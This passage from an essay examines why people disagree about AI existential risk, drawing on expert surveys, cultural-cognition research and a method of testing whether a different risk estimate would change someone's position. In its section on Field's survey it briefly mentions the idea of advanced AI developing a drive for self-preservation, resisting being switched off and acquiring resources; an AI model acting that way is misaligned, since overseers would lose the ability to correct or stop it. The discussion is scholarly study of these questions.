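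How much their disagreement about timing matters therefore depends on a person's values. Someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to act if the worried group is right, and hardly any if the sceptics are right. A longtermist has a reason to act either way, although if the danger is centuries off she might leave most of the work to later generations, who will understand the danger better.

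The institute traced part of the gap to broad assumptions about the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the summary thought this might not be a difference in outlook, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. He also suspected the worried group of bias, because being right would make them some of the most important people who have ever lived.

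Rosenberg and colleagues later described the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025). Koçak and colleagues cite the paper as independent evidence that the disagreement isn't moral, but it supports that claim less than they suggest. None of the institute's four hypotheses was about moral values, and it asked participants for probabilities. Two people could agree on a probability and still disagree about what to do, and the project wasn't designed to test for this.

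### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements and found a similar division over what AI is like. Those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to say that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

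At least one moral belief doesn't follow this division closely. Fifty-seven percent of the experts agreed that some AI systems may have welfare that we should care about, but how experts answered this question had little connection with their answers to the other statements. Field says support was similar across professions, but safety researchers averaged 4.29 on a five-point scale and academics averaged 3.29. Only about ten of the experts were safety researchers, so the gap may be due to chance.

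Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research. Only 21% of the experts knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. Those who knew more about it were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Field also had each expert read one of four short texts, three of which warned about technology, but the warnings had no clear effect.

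About one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, so we can't assume that the results hold for AI experts in general. Among those who did, experts who wanted advanced AI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the claim that we can always switch AI off if it misbehaves, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. The first group may want AI soon because they think it is easy to control, or wanting it may have led them to think so.

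### When values shape beliefs

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues have studied the second possibility under the name *cultural cognition*, the tendency of people to fit their beliefs about risk to the values of the groups they belong to. In 2012, they reported a survey of about 1,500 American adults on climate change. Respondents who knew more science and were better with numbers disagreed with each other more than the rest did, though they should have disagreed less if the cause was a poor understanding of the science. Higher scorers were slightly more worried about the climate if they held egalitarian and communal values, and less worried if they favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

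Kahan's explanation is that a person's opinion about the climate hardly affects the climate, but she can lose friends if it differs from her neighbours'. She therefore has more reason to agree with them than to be right, and if she is clever she will be better at finding arguments for what they believe. Another explanation is that people trust experts who share their values, which may be sensible when they can't check the science themselves.

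In a 2014 experiment, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave Republicans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, but with different solutions. The forecast was accepted by 22% when the solution was regulation and by 55% when it was free-market technology. If people judge AI risk in the same way, someone who hates government control will find the danger less believable when an advocate also calls for a worldwide ban, while someone who already distrusts large companies may believe in it too readily.

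The direct evidence about AI is weak. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimated from survey answers that people who strongly disagreed that AI would make daily life easier had a more than 65% chance of seeing AI mainly as a risk. People who strongly agreed that AI spreads false information had a 56% chance of fearing that it would become uncontrollable. Attitudes and beliefs are clearly correlated in these answers, but either could cause the other, or some people could be more anxious than others about everything.

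If cultural cognition is common, the 11.1% figure understates the influence of values. Two guests might disagree only about forecasts but believe those forecasts because of their values. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this, since they examine where the arguments diverge and leave aside how people came to hold their views.

### When beliefs shape values

Beliefs can also change the values that people say they have. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million can easily say that progress is worth any danger, because he feels safe. If he came to think the risk was one in five, he might not accept that danger for his own children.

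Someone who already expects a catastrophe may likewise adopt a philosophy that makes preventing it the most important thing. She might call herself a longtermist, even though the danger to her own family was enough to persuade her that preventing it mattered. Kulveit suggests that people who think AI will inevitably replace us have a motive to decide that this would be good.

So we can't just ask people whether their position rests on facts or on values. The neighbour might honestly say that he puts progress first, when he actually differs from the mother because he feels safe.

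### Would a different probability change their mind?

It is better to ask whether a person would change position if the probability changed. We could ask the mother whether she would still oppose building superintelligence if the risk were 1%, or one in 10,000, and the neighbour whether he would still want it at 20% or 50% (the figures here are invented). Their answers would show how much risk each person accepts, and we could then see what would happen if they swapped estimates.

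| Her estimate and limit | His estimate and limit | If they swap estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, limit 1% | 0.1%, limit 5% | She would build and he would refuse |
| 10%, limit 1% | 5%, limit 33% | She would still refuse and he would still build |
| 10%, limit 1% | 0.1%, limit 33% | Both would build |

Suppose he wants to build an AI system and she doesn't, and each considers what they would choose if they accepted the other's estimate of the risk. If both would switch sides, their different estimates explain the disagreement, even though the highest risk he would accept is five times hers. If neither would switch, they should stop arguing about the probability and discuss what they want or what AI would bring. If both would build, she could change her mind on learning that the risk is as low as he thinks, but he wouldn't change his on learning that it is as high as she thinks.

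The question has to keep everything else fixed. It should say whether the catastrophe is extinction or a loss of control that people survive, because Barnett would treat these very differently. It should also say how much people gain if all goes well. Otherwise the neighbour may refuse at a 50% risk only because he assumes such a dangerous system wouldn't cure anything.

A survey question also has to make people choose between things they value. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a talk by Soares at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 40%. At least 36% must therefore have agreed despite giving an estimate below 40%. After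 the talk, the median estimate rose from around 50% to around 70%, while agreement rose only to 96%. This is weak evidence that the probability hardly matters to these people, because they had chosen to attend, nearly all of them agreed already, and calling something a priority didn't require them to give anything up. Asking whether they would accept a ten-year delay in new medicines to reduce the risk would have been more informative.

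Some people will refuse to give a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that our uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. If a die has a star on one side that you have seen, and possibly on three others that you haven't, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and a single number would hide that range. If the neighbour thinks the risk from AI is like this, we can ask whether he would still build at the top of his range and whether the mother would still refuse at the bottom of hers. If he won't give a range either, we can ask what an AI system would have to do to change his mind. The sceptics in the 2023 project could answer that. If he can't, his position probably doesn't depend on how dangerous he thinks AI is.
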